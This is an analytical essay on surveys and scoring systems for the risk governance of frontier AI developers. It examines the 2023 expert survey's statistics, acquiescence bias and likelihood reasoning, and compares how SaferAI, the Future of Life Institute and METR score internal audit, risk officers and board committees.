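Thirty-two of 38 respondents agreed that at least two people should make critical decisions about developing and deploying models, and 33 agreed that labs should say publicly how they make such decisions.

The totals differ because some of these statements were optional. The paper's list marks the statements about the board committee and third-party governance audits as optional, but not the one about the CRO. However, the list marks only 19 of the 20 optional statements, and only 38 people responded to the CRO statement, so it was almost certainly the twentieth. Skipping matters when comparing the practices, because the 30 people who supported a board risk committee were 81% of those who responded to that statement but only 59% of the whole sample. The views of the 14 people who skipped it are unknown.

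### What the "I don't know" answers change

Only 56.9% of the experts supported enterprise risk management (ERM), mostly because 13 people, a quarter of the sample, chose "I don't know", the highest number for any statement. Just three disagreed, as many as disagreed with internal audit. Without the "I don't know" answers, agreement rises to 76.3%.

Both percentages are correct. The lower one is support for ERM among all 51 experts, and the higher one is support among those who felt able to judge it. If they had known more, the other 13 might have judged it differently from that group. If all 13 had agreed, support would have been 42 of 51, or 82.4%, still below the figure for internal audit.

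Schuett and colleagues suspected that many respondents didn't know what ERM was or recognise the two examples, and conceded that they should have described it more accessibly. The examples may have confused even people who knew the term, because NIST's framework deals with risks from AI, while ERM is meant to cover all of a company's risks. The result is weak evidence that experts oppose ERM and better evidence that many specialists in AI safety and governance were unfamiliar with an ordinary tool of corporate risk management.

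Excluding "I don't know" answers also changes the ranking. Internal audit is almost level with third-party governance audits at the top of the first column, but falls to fourth of five when those answers are excluded. No one answered "I don't know" about internal audit, so its percentage stays the same while others rise. The paper's headline percentages include these answers but its average scores exclude them, so the two are not directly comparable.

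### Differences between labs, academia and civil society

Respondents from labs were the most supportive overall, with an average score of 1.54 across all statements, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. The pattern was less consistent for the governance statements.

| Average score (−2 to 2) | All | Labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
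| Chief risk officer | 1.38 | 1.53 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| Internal audit | 1.29 | 1.12 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| Third-party governance audits | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.57 | 1.20 |
| Enterprise risk management | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 1.11 |

Lab respondents were less supportive than academics of internal audit and enterprise risk management, but more supportive of a board risk committee and a chief risk officer. Since the committee and the officer would also oversee lab staff, the lower support for internal audit may not reflect a dislike of oversight. The survey didn't ask respondents for their reasons.

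The differences may also be due to chance. On internal audit, the gap between labs and academia is 0.61 points. The paper gives standard errors of 0.23 and 0.14 for the two groups, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.23² + 0.14²), or about 0.27. The gap is more than twice that, which would be notable if it were the only one tested. But the researchers tested all 50 statements, and at the usual 5% level about two or three of 50 tests would look significant even if the groups didn't differ. After correcting for this, they found no significant difference between sectors on any statement.

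The researchers reported that the higher overall average at labs was statistically significant, but their analysis makes the difference look more certain than it is. They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every member of one group with every member of the other. With 25 lab respondents and 13 academics, the statistic could not exceed 25 × 13 = 325, but the reported value is 325,295. The researchers must therefore have counted each rating as a separate observation, although ratings from the same person tend to resemble each other and so provide less evidence than independent ratings would.

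The size of the groups is unclear. The text gives 25 respondents from labs, 13 from academia and 13 from civil society, but a table of results by sector lists 25, 11 and 11 for every statement, including those that many people skipped. Respondents could name more than one sector, which may explain the smaller numbers for academia and civil society. A second table compares labs with everyone else and gives the number of answers behind each average, which for ERM is 17 from labs and 17 from the rest. The averages leave out "I don't know", so eight of the 25 lab respondents must have chosen it and are not counted in the 0.71. The academics' 1.38 is based on at most 11 people.

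### The conclusions of the researchers

Schuett and colleagues concluded that labs need to improve their risk management and that "there seems to be room for improvement when it comes to their risk governance". They urged labs to seriously consider an internal audit function, a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and a customised enterprise risk management framework. They suggested that regulators and standard-setters could also use the results. They noted that the proposed EU AI Act's article on risk management did not explicitly mention any of the four practices.

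The paper also describes the apparent lack of a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team at labs as a "noticeable gap". This is based on the researchers' own reading of public information. None of the 50 survey statements was about what any lab was actually doing.

Schuett makes the claim more strongly in his article on internal audit. In a summary table, he lists as a key challenge that frontier AI developers "do not follow best practices in risk governance", although in the abstract he writes that they "do not seem to follow" them. The article cites the survey, but Schuett again bases this claim on public information, and he adds in a footnote that developers may have such structures without publicising them, or may call them something else.

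### Limitations of the survey

The researchers acknowledge many limitations. The sample was small, although they argue that 92 invitations covered much of a small field. Their choice of experts was subjective and probably favoured people they already knew. One of the named respondents worked at their organisation. People who cared more about the subject may also have been more likely to reply.

For risk governance, the survey's most important limitation is the kind of expertise in its sample. The researchers chose people with a record in AGI safety and governance. These respondents were well placed to judge what a dangerous model might do, but many probably had little experience of how board committees work or fail. The researchers suggest that future surveys include scholars of organisations, safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Former chief risk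 officers or heads of internal audit would also be useful.

The statements were also deliberately abstract, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that this raised agreement. They call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because broad support gives others a starting point for working out the details. That is reasonable for a survey meant to start a discussion, but two people who both agreed that labs should have a "chief risk officer" may have had different jobs in mind, one that could stop a release and one that could only advise. The statements gave no dates either, so some respondents may have meant that labs should act immediately and others that they should act as AGI gets closer.

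Respondents suggested 50 practices that were missing from the list, including the Three Lines Model under its older name, protection for whistleblowers, and controls to prevent one person or group from deploying a system that the company's governance process had found harmful. These suggestions address who can stop a release more directly than a job title alone does, but the full sample did not rate them.

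### Later surveys

Later expert studies have been larger, but they cover different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on which risks deserve priority. It used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer in several rounds and see the group's earlier answers in between.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) was more similar to the 2023 survey. The researchers invited 303 experts in August 2024 and received 76 complete responses. The experts rated how well 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias.

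One measure was "risk-focused governance structures", which combined board risk committees, chief risk officers, internal audit teams, ethics boards and rules requiring several people to authorise a decision. Depending on the kind of risk, 59–79% of the experts agreed that these structures would effectively reduce it. Agreement ranged from 62% to 87% for third-party audits of models before deployment, and from 70% to 91% for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information.

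The combined measure doesn't show how much support any one body had. In a pilot survey, 15 people rated the components separately, and two components, ethics reviews and decisions by at least two people, were among the five lowest-rated of 37 measures. The main survey combined these two with internal audit and the other components, so an expert who valued internal audit highly but thought ethics boards were useless had to give a single answer for both.

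Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. These assumptions rule out most of the ways a governance body can fail. The researchers warn that experts who agreed a measure would work did not necessarily support adopting it, since the survey did not ask them to weigh its costs. The survey is also not a fully independent check on the 2023 one, because Dreksler worked on both and at least three people appear in both published lists of respondents. Only six people in the sample (7.9%) came from industry, whereas about half of the 2023 respondents worked at labs.

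The written comments are more informative than the percentages. Many experts saw the governance structures as a helpful foundation, but several thought they would not be enough on their own, and some wanted strong enforcement and independent oversight. Others worried about bureaucracy, slower innovation and a false sense of security. One expert recalled that companies in finance often gamed such structures or got little from them. This is consistent with Hines and Peters, who found largely symbolic committees at financial institutions.

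## Does agreement that labs should adopt a practice show that they lack it?

When 79% of experts agree that labs should have a chief risk officer (CRO), it is tempting to conclude that labs don't have one and that their governance is weak. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. Experts agree that labs should have X.
2. Labs lack X.
3. A lab that lacks X has weak governance.

Only the first premise comes from the 2023 survey. Schuett and colleagues based the second on public documents, so it is false for any lab that has such a body but never mentioned it publicly. The third requires evidence that X works, which is limited even for banks. None of the premises follows from the others. For example, almost everybody would agree that hospitals should have backup generators, but you couldn't tell from that how many hospitals lack one.

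For most of their paper, Schuett and colleagues separate the claim that labs should adopt a practice from the claim that they lack it. In one passage, however, they describe the high agreement, together with the extra practices that respondents suggested, as "a powerful indicator of the opportunity that exists to improve" what labs do. Agreement alone can't show that labs have room to improve, because experts could have given the same answers about labs that already followed every practice on the list. Elsewhere the researchers write more carefully that it is not always clear how far individual labs follow the practices, and that it seems unlikely that labs follow all of them well enough.

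The second premise also depends on what counts as X. In his later article, Schuett asked whether any developer had a central risk function. He considered OpenAI's Preparedness team, which dealt only with catastrophic risks, and Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, which was mostly concerned with the company's ethics principles. He thought neither managed risk across the whole company, but someone with a looser definition could have counted both as central risk functions.

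As for the third premise, Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with better financial performance, stronger controls and less fraud. He leaves its effect at AI developers to future research. Even if a practice works, a lab without it may have something else that serves the same purpose. For example, a lab with no chief risk officer could give its head of security the power to stop a release.

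### Agreement compared with what labs already did

If agreement showed which practices labs lacked, experts would have agreed more about those practices than about the ones labs already had. A rough check is possible because Schuett and colleagues noted, for many practices, what they could find out about the labs at the time.

| Practice | Public information in spring 2023 | Agree |
|---|---|---|
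| Risk assessment before deployment | Labs already did this extensively | 98.0% |
| Red teaming | Common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 98.0% |
| Monitoring of deployed systems | OpenAI and Google DeepMind did this, and Anthropic probably did | 98.0% |
| Third-party model audits | OpenAI planned them; no similar statement from the other two | 98.0% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws (bug bounties) | OpenAI had a programme; the other two seemed not to | 94.1% |
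| Evaluations after deployment | None found | 97.3% |
| Reporting of safety incidents | None found | 96.1% |
| Emergency response plan | None found | 96.1% |
| Risk assessment before training | None found | 94.1% |
| Internal audit team | None found | 86.3% |
| Board risk committee | None found | 81.1% |
| Chief risk officer | None found | 78.9% |

The three practices that labs already followed, including red teaming, tied for the highest agreement in the survey. The seven with no public evidence of use averaged 90%. Enterprise risk management (ERM), which Schuett later wrote that developers did not seem to practise in its modern, company-wide form, drew only 57%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if agreement showed that labs lacked a practice.

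Low agreement doesn't show a gap either. Third-party model audits had 98% agreement when labs had only planned them, and emergency response plans had 96% although there was no public evidence that labs had them. The subject of a statement seems to predict agreement better than whether labs already did what it recommended. Experts strongly supported tests and emergency measures whether or not labs had them, and were less enthusiastic about corporate bodies. But twelve practices are too few to establish a pattern, and some are hard to classify. For example, before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI commissioned the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, to test the model for risky behaviour, which a lenient assessor would call a third-party audit.

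### How far agreement should change an estimate

Likelihood ratios describe the problem more generally. A likelihood ratio is the probability of some evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The odds of the claim after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose the claim is that a certain lab has no internal audit team, and the evidence is that an expert agrees labs should have one. Then

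odds after = odds before × P(agree | lab has no team) / P(agree | lab has a team)

The numbers that follow are illustrative. If the expert would agree with a probability of 0.9 whether or not the lab has a team, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Somebody who thought there was a 70% chance that the lab had no team should still think so after learning that the expert agrees.

Perhaps the expert is a little more likely to agree if the lab has no team, with a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.8. After all, people who say that a friend should see a dentist usually mean that the friend hasn't been. The expert's agreement would then raise a 70% chance that the lab has no team to about 72%, because the odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, are multiplied by 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 to give 2.63.

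But the experts rated sentences that someone else had written, and the list mixed existing practices with missing ones. They may also find it easier to endorse a practice they have seen work, which would reverse the two probabilities. The ratio would then be 0.8 / 0.9, and the estimate would fall from 70% to 67%. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so even the direction of the change is uncertain.

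One could object that 51 people answered the question, and that many weak clues can add up to a strong one. With the first pair of probabilities, each person who agrees multiplies the odds by 1.125. Each person who doesn't agree multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. In the survey, 44 agreed that labs should have an internal audit team and 7 did not, so the combined ratio is

1.125⁴⁴ × 0.5⁷ ≈ 1.39

which raises the estimate from 70% to 76%. If two more people had agreed, it would have risen to 94%. If two fewer had agreed, it would have fallen to 39%. A method that swings this far on the answers of two people is useful only to someone who knows both probabilities very precisely, and these ones are made up. The calculation also treats the experts as 51 separate witnesses. In fact they had read many of the same papers, and nobody had asked them to report anything they had seen inside a lab.

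### Wording, timing and acquiescence

It is even harder to infer a gap from agreement when a survey statement uses a word such as "appropriate" or "adequate", because respondents can accept the statement without agreeing on what it requires. For example, 37 of 38 respondents agreed that labs should take "adequate measures" against espionage, but an assessor could not use that result to determine whether a particular lab fell short until someone had specified which measures were adequate. The statements about governance bodies are easier to check, because an assessor with access to the company can at least find out whether a committee exists.

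The statements also give no dates. Someone who thought labs would need a CRO only when AGI was close could have agreed with the statement and still believed that no lab had a gap in 2023. Schuett and colleagues suggest that others may have been thinking of the next three to five years, which would mean 2026 to 2028.

Some of the agreement may be due to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. More than a hundred studies have found this tendency in some respondents, according to *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010). The paper describes three explanations, each with some evidence. Some people agree out of politeness, some defer to researchers they see as higher in status, and others answer in a hurry and find it easier to confirm a statement than to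 look for reasons against it. Deference seems unlikely among leading experts answering their peers, but haste is plausible in a survey that took a median of 11 minutes.

Researchers can test for acquiescence by reversing a statement. Saris and colleagues describe an experiment in which one random group was told that doctors "usually" discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, and another that they "rarely" do. Without acquiescence, the share who agree with the first statement should equal the share who disagree with the second. The survey of AI experts had no reversed statements, such as one that labs can manage without internal audit. Agreeing always meant supporting a safety or governance practice, so nobody can tell from the results how much of the agreement was conviction and how much was a habit of agreeing.

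*Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* reports that acquiescence can substantially change estimates of how many people hold a belief. But it probably doesn't explain most of the agreement among the AI experts, since only 42% agreed that labs should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model. Suppose that 10% of respondents would have agreed with anything. Agreement among the rest would then be (0.863 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 85%, for internal audit and 52% for ERM, which is still a majority for both. Acquiescence therefore weakens the first premise slightly. The second premise is unsupported however strongly the experts believed their answers.

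### Who answered, about whom, and when

Each premise needs evidence from different people. The respondents' expertise in AI safety only helped them a limited amount in judging whether risk committees work, and researchers need to ask someone who works at a lab to find out whether it has one. Some of the 25 lab respondents could presumably have said whether their employer had an internal audit team, but nobody asked them.

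The survey also treated labs as a group, which included Microsoft and Meta. Both are listed companies, and Google DeepMind belongs to a third, Alphabet. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard at listed companies. So when Schuett and colleagues remarked that labs did not seem to have an internal audit team, they were probably wrong about some of the companies they counted as labs, unless they meant a team that examines the risks of AI models. Their survey statement was not limited to such teams.

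Assessments of individual companies avoid this problem. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, scores each company separately on criteria that begin with "The company has". One of five companies scored 75% on having an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, and the other four scored zero. The scores for having a committee that advises management on decisions involving risk were 10%, 90%, 90%, 25% and 0%. The average is 43%, which is not close to any company's score.

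The survey's age matters much more for the second premise than for the first. Expert opinion about what a lab should have may stay the same for years, but a lab can appoint a CRO in a week. Practice has already changed for third-party model audits, which Schuett and colleagues described as a plan in 2023. By December 2025, according to Gomez and colleagues, developers were commissioning tests of dangerous abilities from METR, tests for scheming and deception from Apollo Research, and tests of hacking ability from Irregular. Anyone who now cites the 98% agreement as evidence of a gap is citing support for something that developers already do, at least in part.

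Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that independent checks covered company-wide governance or developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks. This more recent finding supports the second premise without relying on the survey.

### What agreement can justify

The best reply to these objections is that a gap is the distance between what a lab does and some standard, so somebody has to propose the standard first. Schuett and colleagues describe a sequence in which companies experiment with governance practices, best practices emerge, standard-setters write them down, and lawmakers make them binding. They intended their survey mainly to help best practices emerge, but they also suggested that labs compare their own practices with the survey's list to look for gaps. Participants at a workshop held during the survey proposed a detailed study of what labs were already doing,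 which would let outsiders make the same comparison. Used this way, the first premise provides the standard, and somebody else measures the labs against it.

The support of lab staff makes this reply stronger, because a lab can more easily dismiss a standard written by outsiders who have never had to release a model than one its own researchers endorse. On average, the lab respondents supported a board risk committee and, less strongly, internal audit. But they spoke for themselves, not their employers, and the people who would have to create these bodies and accept their decisions may disagree.

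Staff can also support a practice that their lab never adopts. Workshop participants named several obstacles to adoption. A lab might be willing to give up profit for safety only if its competitors did the same, or might believe that slowing down would let a less responsible company win the race. It might also worry that a written record of the risks it had identified could be used against it in court. Any of these could keep a lab from setting up an audit team even if all its staff wanted one.

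The standard's authority depends on why the experts agreed, but the survey had no question about their reasons. Agreement among knowledgeable people is some evidence that a practice works, though it is better evidence for red teaming, which many of them knew well, than for a board risk committee, which few of them had probably dealt with. Majority support is enough to put the committee on a checklist and to expect a lab without one to explain what it does instead. An assessor would need to know that explanation before calling the lab's governance weak.

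### A survey that could measure gaps

To find gaps, researchers would have to ask what labs actually do. Saris and colleagues use this kind of question in a third version of the item about doctors, where respondents say how often doctors discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". Someone who firmly believes that doctors should do this could choose any of those answers.

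They call this format "item-specific", because the answer options describe what the researchers want to know. In their experiments across Europe, item-specific questions produced much better data than agree/disagree questions. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) disputes this general advantage, reporting little evidence that such rewriting improves data quality. For measuring gaps, however, the main reason to rewrite the questions is to make them about what a company does. The item about doctors would also need to be more specific, because it asks for impressions of "doctors in general", much as the AI survey asked about "AGI labs".

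A better survey would therefore name a company and a period, ask about something an insider could have observed, and request a supporting document. Its questions might look like this.

| Practice | Question about a named company | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | In the past 12 months, how many times did a team independent of senior management audit the tests for dangerous abilities? | The audit plan and the dates of finished reports |
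| Chief risk officer | Could this officer have stopped the latest major release without the chief executive's consent? | The written release procedure |
| Board risk committee | How many days before the latest major release did the committee receive the test results? | Meeting dates and an agenda with secrets removed |
| Enterprise risk management | How often does one team combine reports on risks from every department? | The contents page of the latest combined report |

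Each question should allow for the possibility that the body does not exist and offer "I don't know" as an answer. Most employees would need that option, since even a good engineer may not know when the board meets. The researchers should therefore choose people likely to know the answers from their work, such as the head of the test team, the person who takes the committee's minutes, or a manager who recently left. Asking several people at different levels of each company would also help. If executives describe a route for reporting bad results to the board but the testers have never heard of it, the researchers have found a gap that published policies would not reveal.

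The documents are necessary because employees have reasons to make their company look good. Suppose, again for illustration, that insiders at a company with an internal audit team report it 95% of the time, and that insiders at a company without one claim to have one 30% of the time. If the chance that a company has no team starts at 70%, an insider who says there is none raises it to 97%, a far larger increase than the two percentage points from an expert's opinion about what labs should do. An insider who says there is a team lowers the chance only to 42%. An insider's report that there is no team is therefore much stronger evidence than a claim that there is one, which needs the support of an audit plan or a finished report.

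Naming companies would make it harder to protect the people who answer. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues collected opinions separately from names and withheld all demographic data. If only four people at a named company know how its risk committee works, their colleagues could guess who had said what. Researchers who name companies could publish results only for those with some minimum number of respondents, and have an outside body check the documents without keeping copies. Some companies would still refuse to take part, perhaps on their lawyers' advice. The researchers would have to report a refusal as missing information, because a company may refuse whether or not it has an audit team.

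The old question would still be worth asking separately, because someone who thinks their company should have an independent audit team, and can show that it doesn't, has identified a gap by their own standard. Many answers would be less clear-cut, since a company may have announced an audit team, or hired someone to lead it who has not yet finished an audit. The possible answers should distinguish between these stages.

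## How is the maturity of risk governance scored?

The maturity of a governance practice is how far it has moved from a promise towards proven use. We can divide it into five ascending levels.

| Rung | What it would mean for internal audit | What an assessor would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The company announces that it will audit its safety practices | The announcement |
| Documented | A charter sets out the team's duties, powers and reporting line | The charter |
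| In place | The company has hired auditors and given them a budget and access to records | Appointments, budget, access rights |
| Used | The team has audited a release and reported to the board | Audit reports, board minutes |
| Shown to work | The team has found faults and managers have fixed them | Follow-up checks by someone outside the team |

Companies don't always progress in this order. At a small developer, a careful engineer may review every test even though no written rule requires it. The practice is in use but undocumented, and it may end when the engineer leaves.

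Auditors make a related distinction between the design of a control and its operation. A control is any check or safeguard, such as a rule about who may change a safety threshold. It is well designed if following it would prevent the problem, and it operates effectively if people followed it throughout the period under audit. In the release example, the control operated as written but was badly designed, because it allowed the product executive to raise the threshold from 60% to 70%. A well-designed control can also fail in operation, for example if a company's rules let only the board change a threshold, but an executive changes one by email and nobody objects.

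An assessor can judge much of a control's design from documents, but needs records of real decisions to judge how it operates. Those records accumulate slowly, because at the release pace that Gomez and colleagues cite, an assessor sees about three major releases a year. A company that breaks its own rule in 30% of releases would still have a 34% chance (0.7³) of not breaking it in any of those three.

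### SaferAI's 65 criteria

The most detailed scoring of developers' governance is in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI. They scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. The criteria are grouped into the four components of Campos and colleagues' framework, each worth 25% of the total score.

Each criterion has a checklist of what a framework should contain, and the scorers choose one of seven levels. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for limited information, 50% for a moderate treatment with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for an excellent treatment and 100% for the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the ends because Stelling and colleagues think telling absence from a bare mention takes more precision than separating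 the middle levels.

Twenty of the criteria concern risk governance.

| Heading | Weight in governance score | Criteria | Weight of each criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | Owners for every key risk; a management risk committee; protocols for go/no-go decisions; escalation procedures for incidents | 6.25% |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | An executive risk officer; a committee advising management; a system for tracking risks; people who can challenge management; risk reports to senior management and the board; a central risk function | 3.3% |
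| Audit | 20% | Internal audit; external auditors | 10% |
| Board oversight | 20% | A board committee overseeing risk decisions; another governing body outside the board | 10% |
| Culture | 10% | Tone from the top; risk culture; speak-up culture | 3.3% |
| Transparency | 5% | Public reporting on risks; public reporting on governance structure; sharing information with industry and government | 1.7% |

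The researchers set the weights according to their own judgement of what matters for effective risk management. Internal audit counts three times as much as an executive risk officer because it is one of two criteria under its heading, while the officer is one of six under a heading of equal weight.

Judging by their wording, the criteria belong on different rungs of the ladder:

- **Stated:** tone from the top, risk culture and public reporting on risks, where a commitment can be enough for credit.
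- **Documented:** go/no-go protocols, escalation procedures, risk reports to the board, speak-up procedures, the description of the governance structure, and information sharing.
- **In place:** risk owners, the risk officer, the tracking system, people who can challenge management, the central risk function, internal audit, the board committee and the outside body.
- **Used:** the management committee and the advisory committee, which should both meet regularly, and reviews by external auditors.
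- **Shown to work:** none.

The placement is approximate, since a company that holds safety drills, for example, has a risk culture in use. But the evidence for all 20 criteria is the company's published framework. A score of 90% for a management committee therefore means that the company described the committee very well, though the committee may never have met. The scale makes this unclear because a score of 90% requires that "implementation appears complete, robust, and mature", which nobody can observe by reading a policy.

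A high score also doesn't establish that the design is good. Stelling and colleagues write that they assess whether commitments are present, not their quality. A company could score well by promising third-party audits and then hire auditors with too little expertise or independence. The scores show at most that a practice has reached the second rung.

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents. The researchers later narrowed the scope because companies publish very different amounts, which could favour the larger ones, and because a research paper may describe something the company has since stopped doing. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but an outsider can't tell whether it was a lasting practice or a single experiment. The narrower scope makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes most of the public evidence that companies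 do what they have promised.

### Working out one score

The Future of Life Institute's sheet of governance scores for five companies, published in July 2025, uses SaferAI's criteria. Under "Audit", Anthropic has 25% for internal audit and 75% for external auditors. Each carries half the weight, so its audit score is

0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 75% = 50%

OpenAI's framework scores 0% for internal audit and 75% for external auditors, which average to 37.5%, rounded to 38%. The 38% alone doesn't show that the framework earned nothing for internal audit. A company with 25% for each would score lower than OpenAI, even though it had begun to describe both kinds of audit.

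Other ways of combining the same scores give very different results.

| Rule | Anthropic (25% and 75%) | OpenAI (0% and 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50% | 38% |
| Internal audit 80%, external auditors 20% | 35% | 15% |
| Internal audit 20%, external auditors 80% | 65% | 60% |
| The lower of the two scores | 25% | 0% |
| The higher of the two scores | 75% | 75% |

Taking the higher score makes sense if either kind of audit can replace the other. SaferAI does something similar for a few criteria outside governance, letting strong external checks make up for weak internal evidence. If each part is useless without the other, it makes sense to take the lower score. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026), a stress test of the US government's AI risk framework, takes the lowest score across a chain of four elements that includes mapping responsibilities and connecting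 them to authority. Naming a responsible person achieves little if that person has no authority to act. Audit falls between these cases because internal and external auditors are each useful alone, but neither fully replaces the other.

The weights of the six headings also matter for some comparisons. On the 2025 sheet, Anthropic scores 48% for governance and OpenAI 38%. OpenAI is ahead only on advice and challenge, which would need almost half the total weight, instead of 20%, for OpenAI to overtake Anthropic. Google DeepMind and Meta are much closer, at 16% and 15%. Moving ten percentage points of weight from board oversight to decision-making would put Meta ahead by 18% to 15%.

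*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) deals with the same problem in scoring countries' laws, so it recommends starting any comparison with the category scores and the notes on evidence. It also advises against treating a small difference in scores as meaningful until someone has tried other weights and measured how closely the scorers agree.

### How far would another scorer agree?

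At SaferAI, one researcher gave the first scores for governance and another for the other three dimensions. Two more reviewed all the scores, and the team discussed them until disagreements were minimal. This probably removed mistakes, but it also means the final scores don't show how much the researchers disagreed at first.

The July 2025 sheet and SaferAI's later paper score Anthropic and OpenAI differently on 5 of the 20 governance criteria for each company, nearly always by 25 points. OpenAI's score for external auditors fell from 75% to 50%, which lowered its audit score from 38% to 25%. Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the analysis, so most of these changes probably come from a second reading of the same text. The totals moved much less, from 48% to 49% for Anthropic and from 38% to 35% for OpenAI, because some criteria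 rose while others fell. The individual scores are therefore less stable than the total, though they are more useful to a company that wants to improve.

In a study of the commitments that companies had made to the US government, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), two authors independently scored 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so statisticians often use Cohen's kappa instead:

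κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two scorers had only two options and each scorer chose both equally often, they would agree half the time by chance. Agreement of 75.6% would then give a kappa of (0.756 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

On a scale with several levels, a weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) compared two assessors who rated 30 security controls from 0 to 3. Their scores matched for 60% of the controls and were within one level for 96.7%. The weighted kappa was 0.58 with a penalty proportional to the gap between scores and 0.73 with a penalty proportional to the square of the gap, so a study has to state which it used. The assessors disagreed most where the evidence was descriptive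 text with no separate document or file to inspect. They had similar trouble with governance controls, such as whether a company had a formal policy for reporting vulnerabilities or only informal guidance that implied one. Safety frameworks consist almost entirely of descriptive text, so people scoring governance will probably have the same difficulty.

Suppose each criterion score has an independent error of about 15 points. With SaferAI's weights, the error would be about 4 points in a company's governance score and about 5.5 points in the difference between two companies. Scoring error could then easily produce a 3-point lead but would be unlikely to produce a 20-point one. A scorer who is strict with every company distorts comparisons less, because the strictness lowers all the scores.

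### The Future of Life Institute's letter grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of fixed weights. Its summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The "Governance and Accountability" domain has four indicators:

- company structure and mandate, which covers whether the company has enforceable commitments to put safety before profit
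- how complete and accessible its whistleblowing policy is to the public
- the quality of that policy compared with international good practice
- the company's reporting culture and its record with whistleblowers.

Three of the four indicators in "Governance and Accountability" concern whistleblowing, so the domain's grade is closer to a grade for whistleblower protection than one for risk governance. Risk owners, risk officers and audit all fall under a single indicator, "Risk Governance", in another domain, "Safety Frameworks". The institute draws on SaferAI's indicators and evidence for that domain, but its own reviewers do the scoring.

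The institute's staff first collect evidence for each indicator from company policies, technical reports, interviews with executives, news investigations and work by other research groups. They also sent the companies a survey of 35 questions, almost half of them about whistleblowing, and five of the nine companies replied. The staff put the evidence into grading sheets, along with notes on relevant laws in China, the EU and several US states.

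Seven outside experts in AI and its governance then grade the companies, though not every expert grades every domain. Each expert gives a company one letter grade for each domain they grade, against an absolute standard, and decides how much weight each indicator should have. The letters convert to numbers, with A worth 4.0, B 3.0, C 2.0, D 1.0 and F zero, and pluses and minuses in between. A company's domain score is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

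This method can assess higher rungs of the ladder than SaferAI's because its evidence includes what companies have done. For example, the reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. SaferAI's scorers read only the framework, so they would have had no reason to consider that.

Outsiders can't retrace how a grade was reached, because the Future of Life Institute keeps each expert's grades confidential. A C could come from two experts who both thought a company mediocre, or from one who gave it a B and another who gave it a D. Outsiders also can't recompute the result with different weights, because each expert used their own. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping the grades consistent. It also says that it can't verify companies' claims and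 has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its survey adds information that companies had not published, but this information is also self-reported.

### METR's comparison without scores

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting development, and records which of the 12 published policies contain each one. It gives no grades, but quotes the relevant passages so readers can judge the wording themselves.

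One of the elements is accountability, which METR defines as an intention to set up internal and external oversight. All 12 policies contain it. SaferAI's governance scores for the same 12 companies range from 7% to 49%. The two results are compatible because METR records only whether a company has stated an intention, while SaferAI rates how much detail and commitment come with it. Similarly, METR counts Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting development, but SaferAI gives it 10% for its policy on pausing.

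METR's approach requires fewer judgements and avoids the risk that readers will over-interpret a two-point gap. But a table that marks every company as having accountability doesn't show whether that means a board committee that can reverse a release or only a vague promise of oversight.

### Do the indicators reward good writing?

SaferAI scores "we may" lower than "we will", reasoning that outsiders can hold a company to a firm commitment but not to a possibility. However, a company can easily write "will". SaferAI gave xAI 50% for tone from the top, partly because xAI's framework states that the company "seriously considers safety and security". According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public report on the model and its tests), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

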